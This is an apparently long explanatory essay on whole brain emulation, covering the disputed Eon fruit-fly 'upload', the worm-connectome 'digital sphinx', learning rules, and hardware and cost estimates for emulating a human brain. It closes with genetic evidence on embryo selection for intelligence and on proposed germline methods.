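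Two days after Andregg's post, Eon Systems published a technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). It describes how engineers connected Shiu's 2024 brain model to NeuroMechFly, a virtual fly body with 87 joints that other researchers had built from an X-ray scan of a different fly. The brain model and the body exchange information every 15 milliseconds. Sugar or dust in the virtual world activates the matching sensory neurons, the brain model runs for that interval, and the software reads the activity of a few output neurons. These are mostly descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain towards the body. Two of them steer, another sets forward speed, others start grooming, and the motor neuron MN9 starts feeding.

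The brain model sends an instruction such as "forward" or "left" to separate control programs that move the legs. Engineers had already trained these programs to imitate the walking of real flies. In a living fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord, the insect's counterpart of a spinal cord, turn such commands into coordinated steps, but Eon's model contains none of these neurons. The engineers chose by hand how strongly each output neuron affects the body. They also added a published model of the fly's visual system, but the company describes its activity as "decorative" because it has little effect on what the simulated fly does.

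Neither the post nor the technical account explains the 91%. It probably comes from the 2024 study, in which the same share of predictions were correct. If so, it measures how often a brain model without a body correctly predicted the effects of stimulating or silencing particular neurons, not how well the virtual fly behaved. Nearly two-thirds of those predictions came from the screen in which "no movement" was usually the right answer. The company's launch text, which Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload* reproduced, instead gives the 2024 model's accuracy in predicting motor behaviour as 95%, which matches its accuracy on the screen alone.

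Neuroscientists objected within days. Alexander Bates, who studies fly brains at Harvard Medical School, said in *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026) that Eon should have compared the virtual fly's behaviour with real data on clearly defined measures. He added that "the fly does not fly". Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University said the company was "not even close" to capturing the full brain, because its model lacked details such as transmitters and the strength of connections. That criticism is slightly unfair, because the model includes estimates of both, although they come from images and nobody has measured them in the living cells. The article also pointed out that Eon had combined data from several animals, so it is unclear which fly the company is supposed to have uploaded.

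Kenneth Hayworth, who heads the Brain Preservation Foundation and advises Eon privately, had warned the company beforehand not to claim an upload without very good evidence. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026) quotes him calling this his "most important (unheeded) advice".

The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* makes the most useful technical criticism, which is that a body with walking and grooming built in will turn almost any input into fly-like movement, even if the input is random or badly timed. The arena makes this worse because it presents one task at a time, each with a single sensible response. A short program with three rules (groom if dusty, eat if there is sugar, otherwise walk on) could have produced a similar video. The video therefore cannot show whether the brain model was doing something more interesting, though it may well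 have been.

Andregg stood by the claim. He told the same reporter that the fly was a "minimum viable product" with many limitations, that uploading comes in "different levels", and that he and his collaborators believed the fly was conscious in a limited sense. Shiu was more cautious in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, where he agreed that the model was not a full copy of a fly and said he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. The technical account lists learning, hormones and internal states as missing, and warns against taking the work as proof that structure alone can reproduce everything a fly does.

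Andregg's idea of levels is reasonable in principle, since nobody knows how much detail an upload requires. But if a generic model that cannot remember anything counts as a low level of upload, then Shiu's brain model was already an upload in 2024, and so are many other models that include some real wiring. Before the controversy, Zanichelli and colleagues, including Shiu, published a scale on which a fixed network ranks lowest for plasticity. The model's neurons are also one step below the scale's minimum for an emulation, which requires several compartments per neuron.

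Some of these faults should be fixable. Andregg blamed the missing motor connections on the map, which covered only the brain, and said Eon planned to scan a brain and body together. Researchers have since published maps that include both the brain and the nerve cord. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new embodied connectome reveals* reports that one appeared in Nature in June 2026, and quotes the Harvard neurobiologist Rachel Wilson comparing earlier maps to "a brain in a vat". The male fly map of September 2026 is another. With such a map, modellers could replace much of the pre-trained walking software with the fly's own circuits, but they would still have to work out how the motor neurons move each muscle.

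### A worm's wiring in a fly's body

About two weeks after Eon's announcement, Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington released a preprint that clearly demonstrated the problem. The team used the connectome of *C. elegans*, a worm with no legs, to control a virtual fruit fly. The resulting model, which they called a "digital sphinx", could walk.

The team fed sensory signals from the fly's body into the worm network and placed an artificial neural network between the worm's motor neurons and the fly's leg muscles. They trained this added network by deep reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for successful actions over many attempts, in this case for matching the leg movements of real flies. The worm's own connections stayed fixed, so only the added network learned, and it learned to turn whatever activity the worm neurons produced into steps.

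Brunton's team used a different method from Eon's. The Transmitter reported that Eon had also used deep reinforcement learning to join the parts, but the company's own account describes connections chosen by hand and controllers trained by imitation. Both systems have the same important weakness, which is that the skill of walking lies outside the connectome. An earlier project had shown that a virtual fly can move well without a connectome. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes an artificial network, trained only on recordings of fly movement, that can make the virtual fly walk and fly along complicated paths.

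The reviewers of *The digital sphinx* at the journal eLife agreed with its warning but found the experiment incomplete. Brunton's team had suggested that a randomly connected network would do just as well as the worm's but had not tested this. One reviewer asked them to try a random network, a shuffled connectome and some other simple system in place of the worm. Two reviewers thought walking might be an unusually easy case. Worm crawling and fly walking are both rhythmic, so the added network may have used a real rhythm in the worm's circuits. Other tasks, such as steering by sight, might be much harder to achieve with a worm's connectome.

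Even with these caveats, a convincing walk is weak evidence for any brain model that works through a trained or pre-programmed body, because the wrong brain can produce the same walk. The obvious test is to swap in the wrong brain on purpose and see whether the behaviour breaks down. Shiu and colleagues did something like this in 2024 when they shuffled the connection strengths in their model and the motor neuron MN9 stopped responding. Their result concerns only one motor neuron, but this check makes it better evidence about the fly's brain than Eon's video. One of the reviewers asked how Brunton's team could have recognised a meaningless model if they had not already known that it contained the wrong animal's brain, and there is no standard answer yet.

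### The unknown rules of learning

These models could not learn from experience even with a perfect map of the fly's brain and a perfect body, because their synapses never change. Synapses in a living brain change at different speeds, according to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026), a memo on AI strategy. Some strengthen or weaken for a few hundred milliseconds after use. Longer-lasting changes develop over minutes to hours, and neurons grow new synapses and lose old ones over days to weeks. Researchers understand the fastest processes well and the slowest poorly. The memo estimates that a model with fixed synapses might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but no longer.

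Fast electrical signals are comparatively easy to study, since an electrode can record thousands of spikes from one cell in an afternoon. A learning rule would have to specify how a given type of neuron, in a given chemical state, changes after a given history of inputs. To observe this directly, researchers would need to follow individual synapses and their molecules for hours or days in an intact brain. The microscopes that can resolve such detail throughout a brain work on dead tissue, so they capture each synapse only once. Neurons in a dish can be measured repeatedly, but they may not behave as they would in an animal. Slow processes also yield less data, because an hour of recording contains 3,600 examples of a one-second process but only one of an hour-long process.

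Neuroscientists do not have strong ideas about which measurements would show what rule the brain uses to learn. The Stanford AI Lab notes that proposed rules range from simple ones, in which a connection strengthens when the two neurons it links fire together, to backpropagation, the method used to train artificial networks. The simple rules look biologically plausible but learn badly. Backpropagation learns well, but many of its features seem impossible in a brain.

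Small errors in an emulation's learning rules could matter. The memo points out that antidepressants, lack of sleep and a change to one amino acid in an enzyme can all affect memory, emotion or thinking style, whereas people who lose large amounts of brain tissue can often still think and speak. It concludes that an emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might resemble the original person on long-term medication, recognisable but with a different temperament and way of learning. The memo also cites sedatives such as Valium, which impair memory, but they work by strengthening fast inhibition between neurons, so they are weak evidence of how sensitive the slow learning rules are. Sleep loss is more relevant because it interferes with making the proteins that fix new memories in place.

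There are three proposals for finding the rules. The one with the lowest equipment costs is to infer them from brain scans and similar large-scale recordings. This is unlikely to work because each measurement averages over thousands or millions of neurons, and many different rules would give the same average.

A more direct method is to grow many types of neuron in dishes, stimulate them in controlled ways, and destroy samples at set times to measure their molecules. The memo's estimate is $50 to $100 per measurement, or about $100 million for a million measurements and $5 billion to $10 billion for 100 million. Nobody knows how many would be enough. A million would cost little compared with scanning a human brain, but 100 million could cost more than the cheapest scan. Each batch of neurons also takes one to three months to mature, regardless of funding.

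The third approach is to simulate pieces of synapse molecule by molecule and derive the rules from the results. With current methods, each simulated measurement costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as a laboratory one. At $100 for a laboratory measurement, a million simulated ones would cost between $100 billion and $1 trillion. Simulation makes sense only if algorithms improve enormously, which advanced AI might achieve, according to the memo. Even then, someone would have to check the derived rules against real neurons.

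According to the memo, the expense might arise only once. If people differ mainly in their wiring and share the same basic rules, every later emulation could reuse those rules. But the memo's example of an enzyme variant that changes how people think suggests that an upload of a particular person would need some adjustment for that person's genes.

### A test that a puppet would fail

The Carboncopies Foundation wants to judge emulations by what happens inside them. Flies, for instance, have a ring of neurons that works as a compass. A patch of activity moves around the ring as the fly turns, and a model built from a fly's wiring should develop the same moving patch without being programmed to. It should also respond differently when hungry or aroused, and carry the memories of the animal it came from. Zanichelli and colleagues add that a model should react correctly when researchers disturb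 it, for example by silencing a group of neurons, because a network that has only learned typical activity will probably fail in unfamiliar conditions.

Memory is the hardest version of this test. *Notable progress has been made in whole brain emulation*, an enthusiastic post about the Shiu model, still doubts that anyone understands learning well enough to build a mouse emulation that could memorise a maze. An experiment could test this in two stages. Researchers would first teach a mouse a maze, map its brain and run a model built from the map in a virtual copy of the maze. If the map had captured the memory, the model would take the correct turns, while a model of an untrained mouse in the same virtual body would not. The researchers would then put the first model in a new maze and see whether it learned the route in about as many attempts as a living mouse.

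The first stage would show that a scan can preserve what one individual has learned, which mind uploading requires. Comparing the model with one of an untrained mouse would avoid the problem seen with the sphinx, because a well-designed body would help both models equally. The second stage would test the learning rules, without which even an accurate copy of a person could not remember a conversation the next day. Researchers could try both stages much sooner on a fly than on a mouse, since flies can learn to avoid a smell that comes with an electric shock.

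Eon hopes to emulate a mouse brain within about two years of its fly announcement. No complete mouse connectome exists. Andregg considers scanning "a known engineering problem" and thinks the biggest uncertainty is how to model neurons.

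## How fast an emulated person would run and what it would cost

The usefulness of a working emulation of a person would depend on how fast it could think and how much hardware each copy needed. Writers in the 2000s and 2010s expected emulated people to think thousands of times faster than their originals and to multiply cheaply. A 2026 calculation suggests they would run at a few times human speed at most, with each copy using about 20,000 AI chips at a cost of $40,000 an hour.

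### The case for fast, cheap copies

Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* that an emulation running 10,000 times faster than a brain could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. This was more an illustration of what such speed would mean than a forecast.

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, did make forecasts in *The Age of Em* (2016). The book describes an economy of emulated people, or "ems", whom anyone with enough hardware can copy and run at different speeds. A "kilo-em" thinks 1,000 times faster than a person, and Hanson estimated that most ems would run within a factor of four of that speed. Hardware would be the main cost of their labour, so their wages would fall with the price of computing.

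Hanson bases his argument for speed on the brain's parallel design. Neurons are slow, but billions of them work at once, so an engineer could double an em's speed by spreading its neurons over twice as many processors. This would also double the cost of running it, so an hour of its thought would cost the same at any speed up to some limit. In the chapter *Scales*, Hanson calls this limit the "top cheap" speed. He thought it might be very high, because nerve fibres carry signals at 0.5 to 120 metres a second, while circuit boards carry them at about half the speed of light, at least a million times faster.

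Hanson also assumed in *The Age of Em* that AI would be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrived, so no cheaper machine would compete for their jobs. By late 2026 that assumption looked very unlikely to hold.

### From neurons to chips

The newer calculation comes from Damon Binder's memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*. Binder, a physicist by training, studies risks from biology and advanced AI at the funder Coefficient Giving, according to AI Frontiers' profile *Damon Binder*. He wrote the memo with Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.6. He says the ideas are his and that he edited the main text extensively, but the model wrote most of the appendices, which contain the detailed arithmetic.

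Binder starts from a scenario that Zanichelli and colleagues consider moderately complex. It divides each neuron into five compartments and tracks the ion channels in each, using equations that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley developed from experiments on squid. Its synapses weaken or strengthen briefly with use. The computer updates everything 10,000 times a second, which takes 3.45 million operations a second for each neuron and 80,000 for each synapse:

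86 billion neurons × 3.45 million = 3 × 10^17 operations a second

170 trillion synapses × 80,000 = 1.4 × 10^19 operations a second

Synapses therefore account for 98% of the work. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip, performs about 67 trillion operations a second on this kind of problem. Its top speed on AI models is about 15 times higher, but that speed relies on circuits for multiplying dense grids of numbers, which are a poor fit for the brain's sparse, irregular wiring. The arithmetic alone would need 209,000 H100s. Reading every synapse at every step would also require moving 27 exabytes of data a second, so Binder raises the estimate to between 400,000 and one million chips.

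Most of that work is unnecessary because neurons in the cortex fire only one to five times a second, so no spike has arrived in at least 99.9% of the updates. Between spikes, a synapse's state decays along a known curve, so a program can wait until the next spike to calculate the current state, which takes about 100 operations. At one spike a second, this cuts the synapses' arithmetic 800-fold. The neurons' own equations still have to run at every step, and graphics chips handle scattered updates badly, so Binder assumes that the whole simulation becomes only 10 to 50 times cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues caution that the savings shrink in large, densely connected networks with many spikes, and that little existing software works this way.

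Binder also halves the precision of the numbers and adds long-term learning, which the original scenario left out. The arithmetic then needs only about 5,000 chips, and memory becomes the limit. The chips have to hold the strength, targets and recent history of every synapse, whether or not it is active. For 170 trillion synapses, that takes 3 to 5 petabytes, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory. El Capitan, one of the world's most powerful supercomputers, has 5.4 petabytes, about enough for one emulated person.

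At 3.5 petabytes, an emulation would fill the memory of 44,000 H100s. Binder gives a range of 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, and uses 20,000 for most of his comparisons. The lower figures assume the emulation can discard many of its weakest synapses and shrink to 2 petabytes or even 1. Nobody has validated discarding synapses this way in a detailed brain model, and it seems especially risky for an upload, because some of the person's memories may depend on weak synapses. An emulation that keeps all its synapses would be at the top of Binder's range or slightly above it.

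The human-scale simulation at Fudan University met the same limit with much simpler neurons. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022) reports that memory size largely determined how many neurons the team could load on each processor. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), by the same team, attributes the slow speed of such simulations to memory and communication rather than arithmetic.

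### Why the speed stops at a few times human

Spikes constantly pass between neurons on different chips, so every chip has to finish one step before any can start the next. Each step covers 0.1 milliseconds of the brain's time. To run at N times human speed, the machine must finish the calculation and communication for each step within 100/N microseconds.

With 20,000 chips, each chip holds about 4.3 million neurons and needs 11 microseconds to update them. At five times human speed, each simulation step lasts 20 microseconds, which leaves 9 microseconds for transmitting spikes. At ten times human speed, a step lasts 10 microseconds, which is too short even to update the neurons. At 100 times, it lasts one microsecond, about as long as a single message takes to cross the network and return. Binder concludes that emulations could run at up to about five times human speed.

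Even that looks optimistic on his own figures. At normal speed, with neurons firing once a second, simulating the synapses generates 10 to 15 petabytes of memory traffic a second. The 20,000 H100s have a combined peak memory bandwidth of about 60 petabytes a second, but scattered reads and writes achieve only 10–30% of that, or 6 to 18 petabytes a second. Using lower precision and discarding some synapses would reduce the traffic by perhaps 60%. The emulation could then run at between one and just under five times human speed, or more slowly if neurons fire more often.

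More chips would increase the speed, as Hanson expected. With 200,000, each would need only about one microsecond to update its neurons. If memory were fast enough and spikes took one more microsecond to arrive, the emulation could run at nearly 50 times human speed. It would cost ten times as much to run, but an hour of thought would still cost about $8,500. Careful programming could also loosen the timing requirements. Even the fastest nerve fibre takes 0.8 milliseconds to carry a signal across 10 centimetres of brain, so chips that hold distant regions need to exchange spikes only about once every eight steps.

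Running an emulation at a thousand times human speed would be much harder. Each step would last a tenth of a microsecond. A signal at half the speed of light travels 15 metres in that time, and a hall with hundreds of thousands of chips is far larger than that. Hanson's comparison of signal speeds is correct for a single wire and a single nerve fibre, but it leaves out how much larger the machine is than a brain and the time each chip spends updating millions of neurons.

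### The price of an hour's thought

Renting an H100 costs about $2 an hour, so renting 20,000 costs about $40,000 an hour, or $350 million a year for one emulation running continuously. An hour of the emulation's thought would cost $40,000 if it ran at human speed and $8,000 if it ran at five times human speed. A senior professional costs about $200 an hour, so emulated labour would cost 40 to 200 times as much. A faithful emulation would presumably also need sleep, and those hours would cost the same to run.

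Hanson's own reasoning helps explain why a slower emulation would not be cheaper. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* describes how he compared the costs of computing and memory. A slower emulation needs less computing but just as much memory, so slowing it down saves money only until memory becomes the main expense. AI Impacts reports that this point came at around one ten-billionth of human speed with the hardware prices he used. In Binder's calculation, memory is already the main expense at normal speed, so the cheapest way to buy an emulation's time is to run it as fast as its chips allow and switch it off afterwards. Ordinary cloud storage for a dormant copy of 3.5 petabytes costs about $70,000 a month, less than two hours of running time.

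The price would have to halve between 5.3 and 7.6 times to match the $200 professional. How long that takes depends on which part of the hardware determines the price. Zanichelli and colleagues report that every two years, peak processing speed has tripled, memory bandwidth has grown 1.6-fold, and bandwidth between chips has grown 1.4-fold. El Capitan has 540 times as much memory as a leading supercomputer of 2004. The table shows what would happen if prices fell at each of these rates.

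| Hardware trend | Years per halving of cost | Years to reach $200 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Processing speed | 1.3 | 7–10 |
| Memory capacity of top supercomputers | 2.2 | 12–17 |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.9 | 16–23 |
| Bandwidth of links between chips | 4.1 | 22–31 |

These trends measure performance, so prices may not follow them exactly. The memory rows are the most relevant because memory determines how many chips are needed. The wait for cheaper hardware would start when someone had a working emulation, unless prices had already fallen by then.

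The cost gap with AI is much wider. A 2,000-word memo takes an AI model about 3,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which cost 3 to 9 cents at the prices Binder used. If an emulated expert needed three hours of thought for the same memo, it would cost $24,000 to $120,000. This comparison favors the AI model a little, because the model may generate far more text while reasoning and checking its work than it delivers. If it used a thousand times as many tokens, its memo would cost $30 to $90, which is still hundreds of times less than the emulated expert's.

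A millionfold cost gap between emulation and AI would take 20 halvings to close. Cheaper chips alone would never close it, because they reduce both costs by the same proportion. Emulation software would have to improve in efficiency faster than AI software. That seems unlikely, because AI developers can change anything that makes a model cheaper, whereas an emulation has to stay faithful to a particular brain.

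### How many the world could run

Binder uses chip projections from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* scenario, which put the world's stock of AI computing at the equivalent of 40 million H100s at the end of 2026 and 100 million a year later. At 20,000 H100s per emulation, all of that hardware could run 2,000 emulations in 2026 and 5,000 in 2027. One percent of it could run 20 in 2026 and 50 in 2027, or half as many if emulations have to keep all their synapses. Twenty emulations running at five times human speed would do the work of about 100 people.

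A leading AI model needs 8 to 16 H100s for each running copy, so the same one percent of the 2026 stock could run 25,000 to 50,000 copies. Future models may be larger, but even if each copy needed 100 chips, 4,000 could run. Copying an emulated person's file would be as easy as Hanson imagined, but each running copy would need a large data centre of its own.

### How much detail a mind needs

A much lower estimate of the brain's computing power has been influential in AI forecasting. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, estimated the computing power needed to perform tasks as well as a brain does, given the right software. One of his methods was to count the spikes that reach synapses, roughly 10^14 a second, each of which may take 1 to 100 operations to process. He also looked at artificial vision systems and at the limits that the brain's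 energy supply puts on computation. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 operations a second would be enough, and less than 10% likely that more than 10^21 would be needed.

Fifteen H100s cost $30 an hour and can perform 10^15 operations a second even on irregular work. If an emulation needed no more than that, it would cost less than the professional at $200 an hour. Researchers still disagree about how many operations a second an emulation would need. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), a paper on the world's total computing capacity, uses 10^16 for the brain and gives the range in the literature as 10^15 to 10^17.

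Carlsmith's estimate is compatible with Binder's because it covers any software that performs the brain's tasks, such as an AI system of human ability, and such software does not have to copy anybody's brain. Carlsmith also set memory aside, warning that computers able to match the brain would have to meet further constraints on it. The two estimates are closer on synapses than they first appear. Once Binder's program skips idle synapses, its synapses need about 1.7 × 10^16 operations a second, within the range of 10^13 to 10^17 that Carlsmith found plausible. Nearly all the remaining arithmetic in Binder's estimate comes from simulating neurons in detail.

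Simpler neurons would need far less computation. The leaky integrate-and-fire rule in Shiu's fly model takes 4,000 to 40,000 operations a second per neuron, roughly 90 to 900 times fewer than the five-compartment version. Chips would finish each step sooner, so the emulation could run faster if memory and the network were fast enough. The hourly cost of running it would hardly change, because the synapses would still fill about as much memory. Schons estimates that a human brain with the simplest possible neurons would need about 20,000 graphics chips, the same number as Binder's central estimate.

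A more detailed emulation would cost more. Zanichelli and colleagues think that a highly realistic neuron might need hundreds of compartments. With 250 compartments each, the neurons alone would require 115,000 H100s to run at human speed. According to AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated in 2008 that an emulation would need 10^18 operations a second to model a network of spiking neurons, 10^22 to model the cells' detailed electrical behaviour and 10^25 to include their metabolism as well. Emulating one person at 10^22 operations a second would take about 150 million H100s, more than the projected world total for 2027.

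### Memory for each synapse

If five-compartment neurons are detailed enough, cost depends most on how much fast memory each synapse is assumed to need. The first three rows of this table use Binder's memory figures before he rounds the number of chips. The last row is a hypothetical case in which each synapse uses one byte.

| Assumption | Memory (petabytes) | H100s | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
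| Every synapse kept | 3.5 | 44,000 | $88,000 |
| Some weak synapses discarded | 2 | 25,000 | $50,000 |
| Most synapses discarded | 1 | 12,500 | $25,000 |
| One byte per synapse | 0.17 | 2,100 | $4,300 |

Binder estimates that specifying a synapse's connections, type and strength takes about 100 bits, or 12 bytes. For the whole brain, this comes to about 2 petabytes before the model includes any learning. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* gives a lower figure, about 1 petabyte for everything the cortex stores. To match the $200 professional on cost while running at five times human speed, an emulation would have to fit on 500 H100s, which allows less than two bits per synapse. That seems too little to record even which neurons a synapse connects, so a faithful emulation would need different hardware to become affordable.

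Some of that hardware may be easy to get. Nvidia's H200 combines nearly the same processor with 141 gigabytes of memory, which would reduce the number of chips needed by more than 40%, though each one costs more. Neuromorphic chips go further by placing memory beside many small processors and doing most of their work only when a spike arrives. *The case for emulating insect brains* (2018) describes one such machine, SpiNNaker, which had simulated a patch of cortex with 80,000 simple neurons and could in principle simulate up to a billion in real time.

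Hala Point, an Intel neuromorphic system at Sandia National Laboratories in the US, has room for 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. Seventy-five such systems would hold as many neurons as a human brain, but holding as many synapses would take more than 1,300. Existing neuromorphic machines are experimental, and they could still become much cheaper than graphics chips if they were built for brain emulation in large numbers. They suit simple neuron models best, because the variables in Hodgkin and Huxley's equations change continuously and leave few idle moments to skip.

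### Distilling an emulation

Distillation could avoid the memory problem. AI developers already use it to make models cheaper, by training a small network to reproduce the outputs of a large one. A small network trained to reproduce an emulation's outputs might need computing power closer to Carlsmith's estimate than to Binder's.

How well this works depends on what the small network can learn from. If the brain divides neatly into regions, engineers could train a replacement for each one on that region's incoming and outgoing spikes. An emulation produces enormous numbers of spikes, so training might be quick and fairly cheap. If only the person's words and actions are useful, each hour of running time yields far less information.

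Binder thinks distillation could probably capture how someone responds over the next few seconds, but he is much less confident that it could capture how their beliefs and memories would develop over months or years. Collecting the training data for that might require running the full emulation through months or years of experience. At five times human speed, ten years of experience would take two years to run and cost about $700 million, and developers might need many such runs to see how the person reacted to different events. Putting an emulated person through years of life to produce training data may also be seriously wrong if emulations have experiences.

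A distilled network might also be only a simulation of the person, like the language model trained on a diary, though it would have learned from much richer data. It could answer routine questions in the person's style but would be less reliable for decisions unlike any in its training data, which are probably the ones where someone would want a particular person's judgement.

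## Genetic evidence on raising intelligence before birth

Emulation has to rebuild a brain in software before anyone can improve it, whereas germline methods change only the starting genes and let the brain develop normally. Parents can already choose among their embryos by predicted intelligence, but picking the best of ten probably adds only 2 to 7 IQ points. Proposals for gains of 50 points depend on laboratory methods that nobody has yet completed in human cells.

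### How a polygenic score works

Twin studies attribute about half of the differences in general intelligence between people to genes. Thousands of genetic variants contribute, nearly all of them with tiny effects. To find them, researchers collect DNA and test results from hundreds of thousands of people. At each of a million or so places where people commonly differ by one letter of DNA, they check whether people with more copies of one version do slightly better on average. A polygenic score adds up the results for one person:

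score = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₃x₃ + …

Here x is the number of copies of a variant that the person carries (0, 1 or 2), and β is the variant's estimated effect. Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Heritable polygenic editing* that one variant typically changes a trait by less than about 1% of its standard deviation. Each common variant linked to height adds at most about a millimetre, but a score built from 12,000 of these variants has a standard deviation of about 4 centimetres.

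Researchers judge a genetic score by R², the share of the variance in test results that it predicts, which equals the square of the correlation between score and result. Among unrelated people, scores built from published data reach about 11% for cognitive abilities. A newer commercial score reaches 16.4% on a short reasoning test in UK Biobank, a large British medical database. Its developers tested it on people whose data they had not used to build it, but outsiders cannot reproduce the result because the developers have kept the formula secret.

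### Why siblings are the right comparison

Some of a score's accuracy in predicting differences among unrelated people comes from differences between their families. Parents with genetic variants that favour education tend to pass them on and also to provide a home that encourages learning. People also tend to have children with partners of similar ability, and groups with different ancestry can differ in wealth and schooling as well as in genes. None of this helps a couple choose an embryo, because all their embryos have the same parents and would grow up in the same home. The couple needs to know how well the score predicts differences between siblings, which depend on which genes each child happens to inherit from each parent.

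*Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs*, a study from King's College London, tested whether the fraternal twin with the higher polygenic score also did better on tests at ages from 7 to 25. The twins were born in England and Wales between 1994 and 1996. In adulthood, the score's correlation with intelligence was 0.30 among unrelated people but only 0.15 within twin pairs. The score therefore explained 9% of the variance in intelligence among unrelated people and about 2% within pairs.

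The figure for height scores fell much less, from 0.61 to 0.53, so the method itself does not seem to be the cause. Family background explains much of the drop for the cognitive and educational traits. Their within-family figures averaged 57% of those for unrelated people, rising to 78% once the team adjusted for the parents' education, jobs and income.

The commercial score held up much better. In 4,642 pairs of UK Biobank siblings, its correlation fell only from 0.41 to 0.36 within families, which leaves an R² of nearly 13%. It performed about as well in 736 pairs of American children. The developers think this is too low, because the Biobank test has just 13 questions and people who retake it often get a different result. Correcting for this noise raises the within-family correlation to 0.46 and R² to 21%. The correction is standard, and parents presumably care about ability rather than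 the result of a five-minute test, but the correction depends on knowing how noisy the test is.

These findings are hard to reconcile. The undisclosed method does not explain the small drop, since the developers saw a similar pattern with a score they built from published data. The King's estimate for adults comes from only about 1,000 twin pairs, but even the top of its margin of error (0.07 to 0.23) is well below 0.36. Nobody seems to have tested both scores on the same families. Until someone does, an R² of 5% is a cautious assumption for choosing embryos and 12% is a fairly optimistic one.

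### The best of ten embryos

The gain from choosing an embryo depends on how much the embryos differ, how many there are and how much the score predicts. Siblings' scores have about half the variance found in the whole population, so their standard deviation is smaller by a factor of √2. The highest of ten random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. One standard deviation of score predicts √R² standard deviations of ability, and one standard deviation of ability is 15 IQ points:

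IQ gain ≈ 15 × 1.54 × √(R²/2)

At an R² of 12%, this gives 15 × 1.54 × √0.06, or about 5.7 points. At 5% it gives 3.7 points. The table extends the calculation to other numbers of embryos.

| R² within families | Best of 5 | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (King's twins as adults) | 1.8 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 5.2 |
| 5% | 2.8 | 3.7 | 5.9 | 7.7 |
| 12% | 4.3 | 5.7 | 9.2 | 11.9 |
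| 21% (commercial score, corrected for noise) | 5.7 | 7.5 | 12.2 | 15.8 |

Selecting from a hundred times as many embryos only about doubles the gain. Visscher and colleagues cite calculations that a couple would need tens of thousands of embryos to shift a trait by one standard deviation. The formula gives a similar figure, about 25,000 embryos for 15 IQ points at an R² of 12%.

Most couples would gain less than the "best of ten" column suggests. A typical cycle of in vitro fertilisation (IVF) produces about five embryos, according to *Superbabies*, an essay on genetic enhancement, and the chosen embryo may not lead to a birth. Scores also work less well for people whose ancestry differs from that of the original study participants. The commercial score kept 66% of its effect among African American children, which would cut a gain of 5.7 points to 3.8.

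Nucleus Genomics, an American company, advertises a larger number. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reports that the company's model projects a difference of 14.3 points among ten embryos. *A Peter Thiel-backed startup says its AI can find a 14-point IQ* (Komando, 2026) describes it as a gap between embryos. The highest and lowest of ten are on average 3.08 standard deviations apart, so a 14.3-point gap between them implies an R² of about 19%, close to the noise-corrected figure for the commercial score. But parents who did no testing would get an average embryo, not the worst one, so they would gain half the gap from testing, about 7 points. For 14.3 points to be the gain over an average embryo, the score would have to predict 77% of the variance, which is more than twin studies attribute to genes altogether.

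### Selecting more than once

In 2014, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom proposed iterated embryo selection as a way around these limits. Researchers would choose the embryos with the highest scores, turn stem cells from them into eggs and sperm, and combine these to make new embryos. They could repeat the cycle as often as they liked, which amounts to selective breeding without waiting for each generation to grow up. Five rounds of picking the best of ten could add up to 28 points at an R² of 12%, or somewhat less because each round uses up some of the genetic variation.

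The method requires in vitro gametogenesis, making eggs or sperm from other cells in a dish. Nobody can yet do this reliably enough to produce a human child. It may also be slow, because eggs take about six months to mature in the body and, according to *Superbabies*, lab-made ones could take as long.

In *Meiosis is all you need*, a developmental biologist who writes as Metacelsus suggested a shortcut called iterated meiotic selection. Meiosis, the cell division that makes eggs and sperm, shuffles a cell's paired chromosomes and leaves each daughter cell with a single set. Researchers would trigger meiosis in a dish, read the DNA of the resulting cells, fuse two of the best to restore the pairs, and start again. They would make an embryo only at the end. Meiosis itself takes hours rather than months.

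Getting human cells to complete meiosis is difficult. Other groups had published methods, but attempts to reproduce them failed. *Superbabies* reported that Metacelsus had solved the problem, but he corrected this in a comment underneath. His cells began meiosis and got about three-quarters of the way through, but he had not yet produced any with a single set of chromosomes, which are the cells needed for selection and fusion.

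Chromosome selection would assemble a genome from whole chromosomes. Each parent has two copies of each of the 23 chromosomes and passes on one, usually a mixture of the two. If a laboratory could pick the better copy every time, it would make 46 choices for one child. The better of two random draws is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean. If every chromosome matters equally, the total gain is 0.56 × √46, or about 3.8 standard deviations of the score, compared with 1.1 for the best of ten embryos. At an R² of 12%, that would be worth about 20 IQ points, from one couple in one generation. The gain is larger than with embryo selection because each chromosome is chosen separately, while choosing an embryo means accepting all its chromosomes together, and even the best of ten contains many inferior copies.

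Moving chromosomes around is much harder than choosing them. In his technical survey *Methods for strong human germline engineering*, Benson-Tilsen acknowledges that every specific plan so far has major gaps. Chromosomes are tiny, sorting machines would probably break them, and the DNA in sperm is so tightly packed that it is hard to read or handle. His earlier post *Chromosome selection* (2022) described a variant he thought was already feasible, in which cells with four copies of each chromosome lose half of them at random. But it produces only ordinary cells with paired chromosomes, not eggs or sperm.

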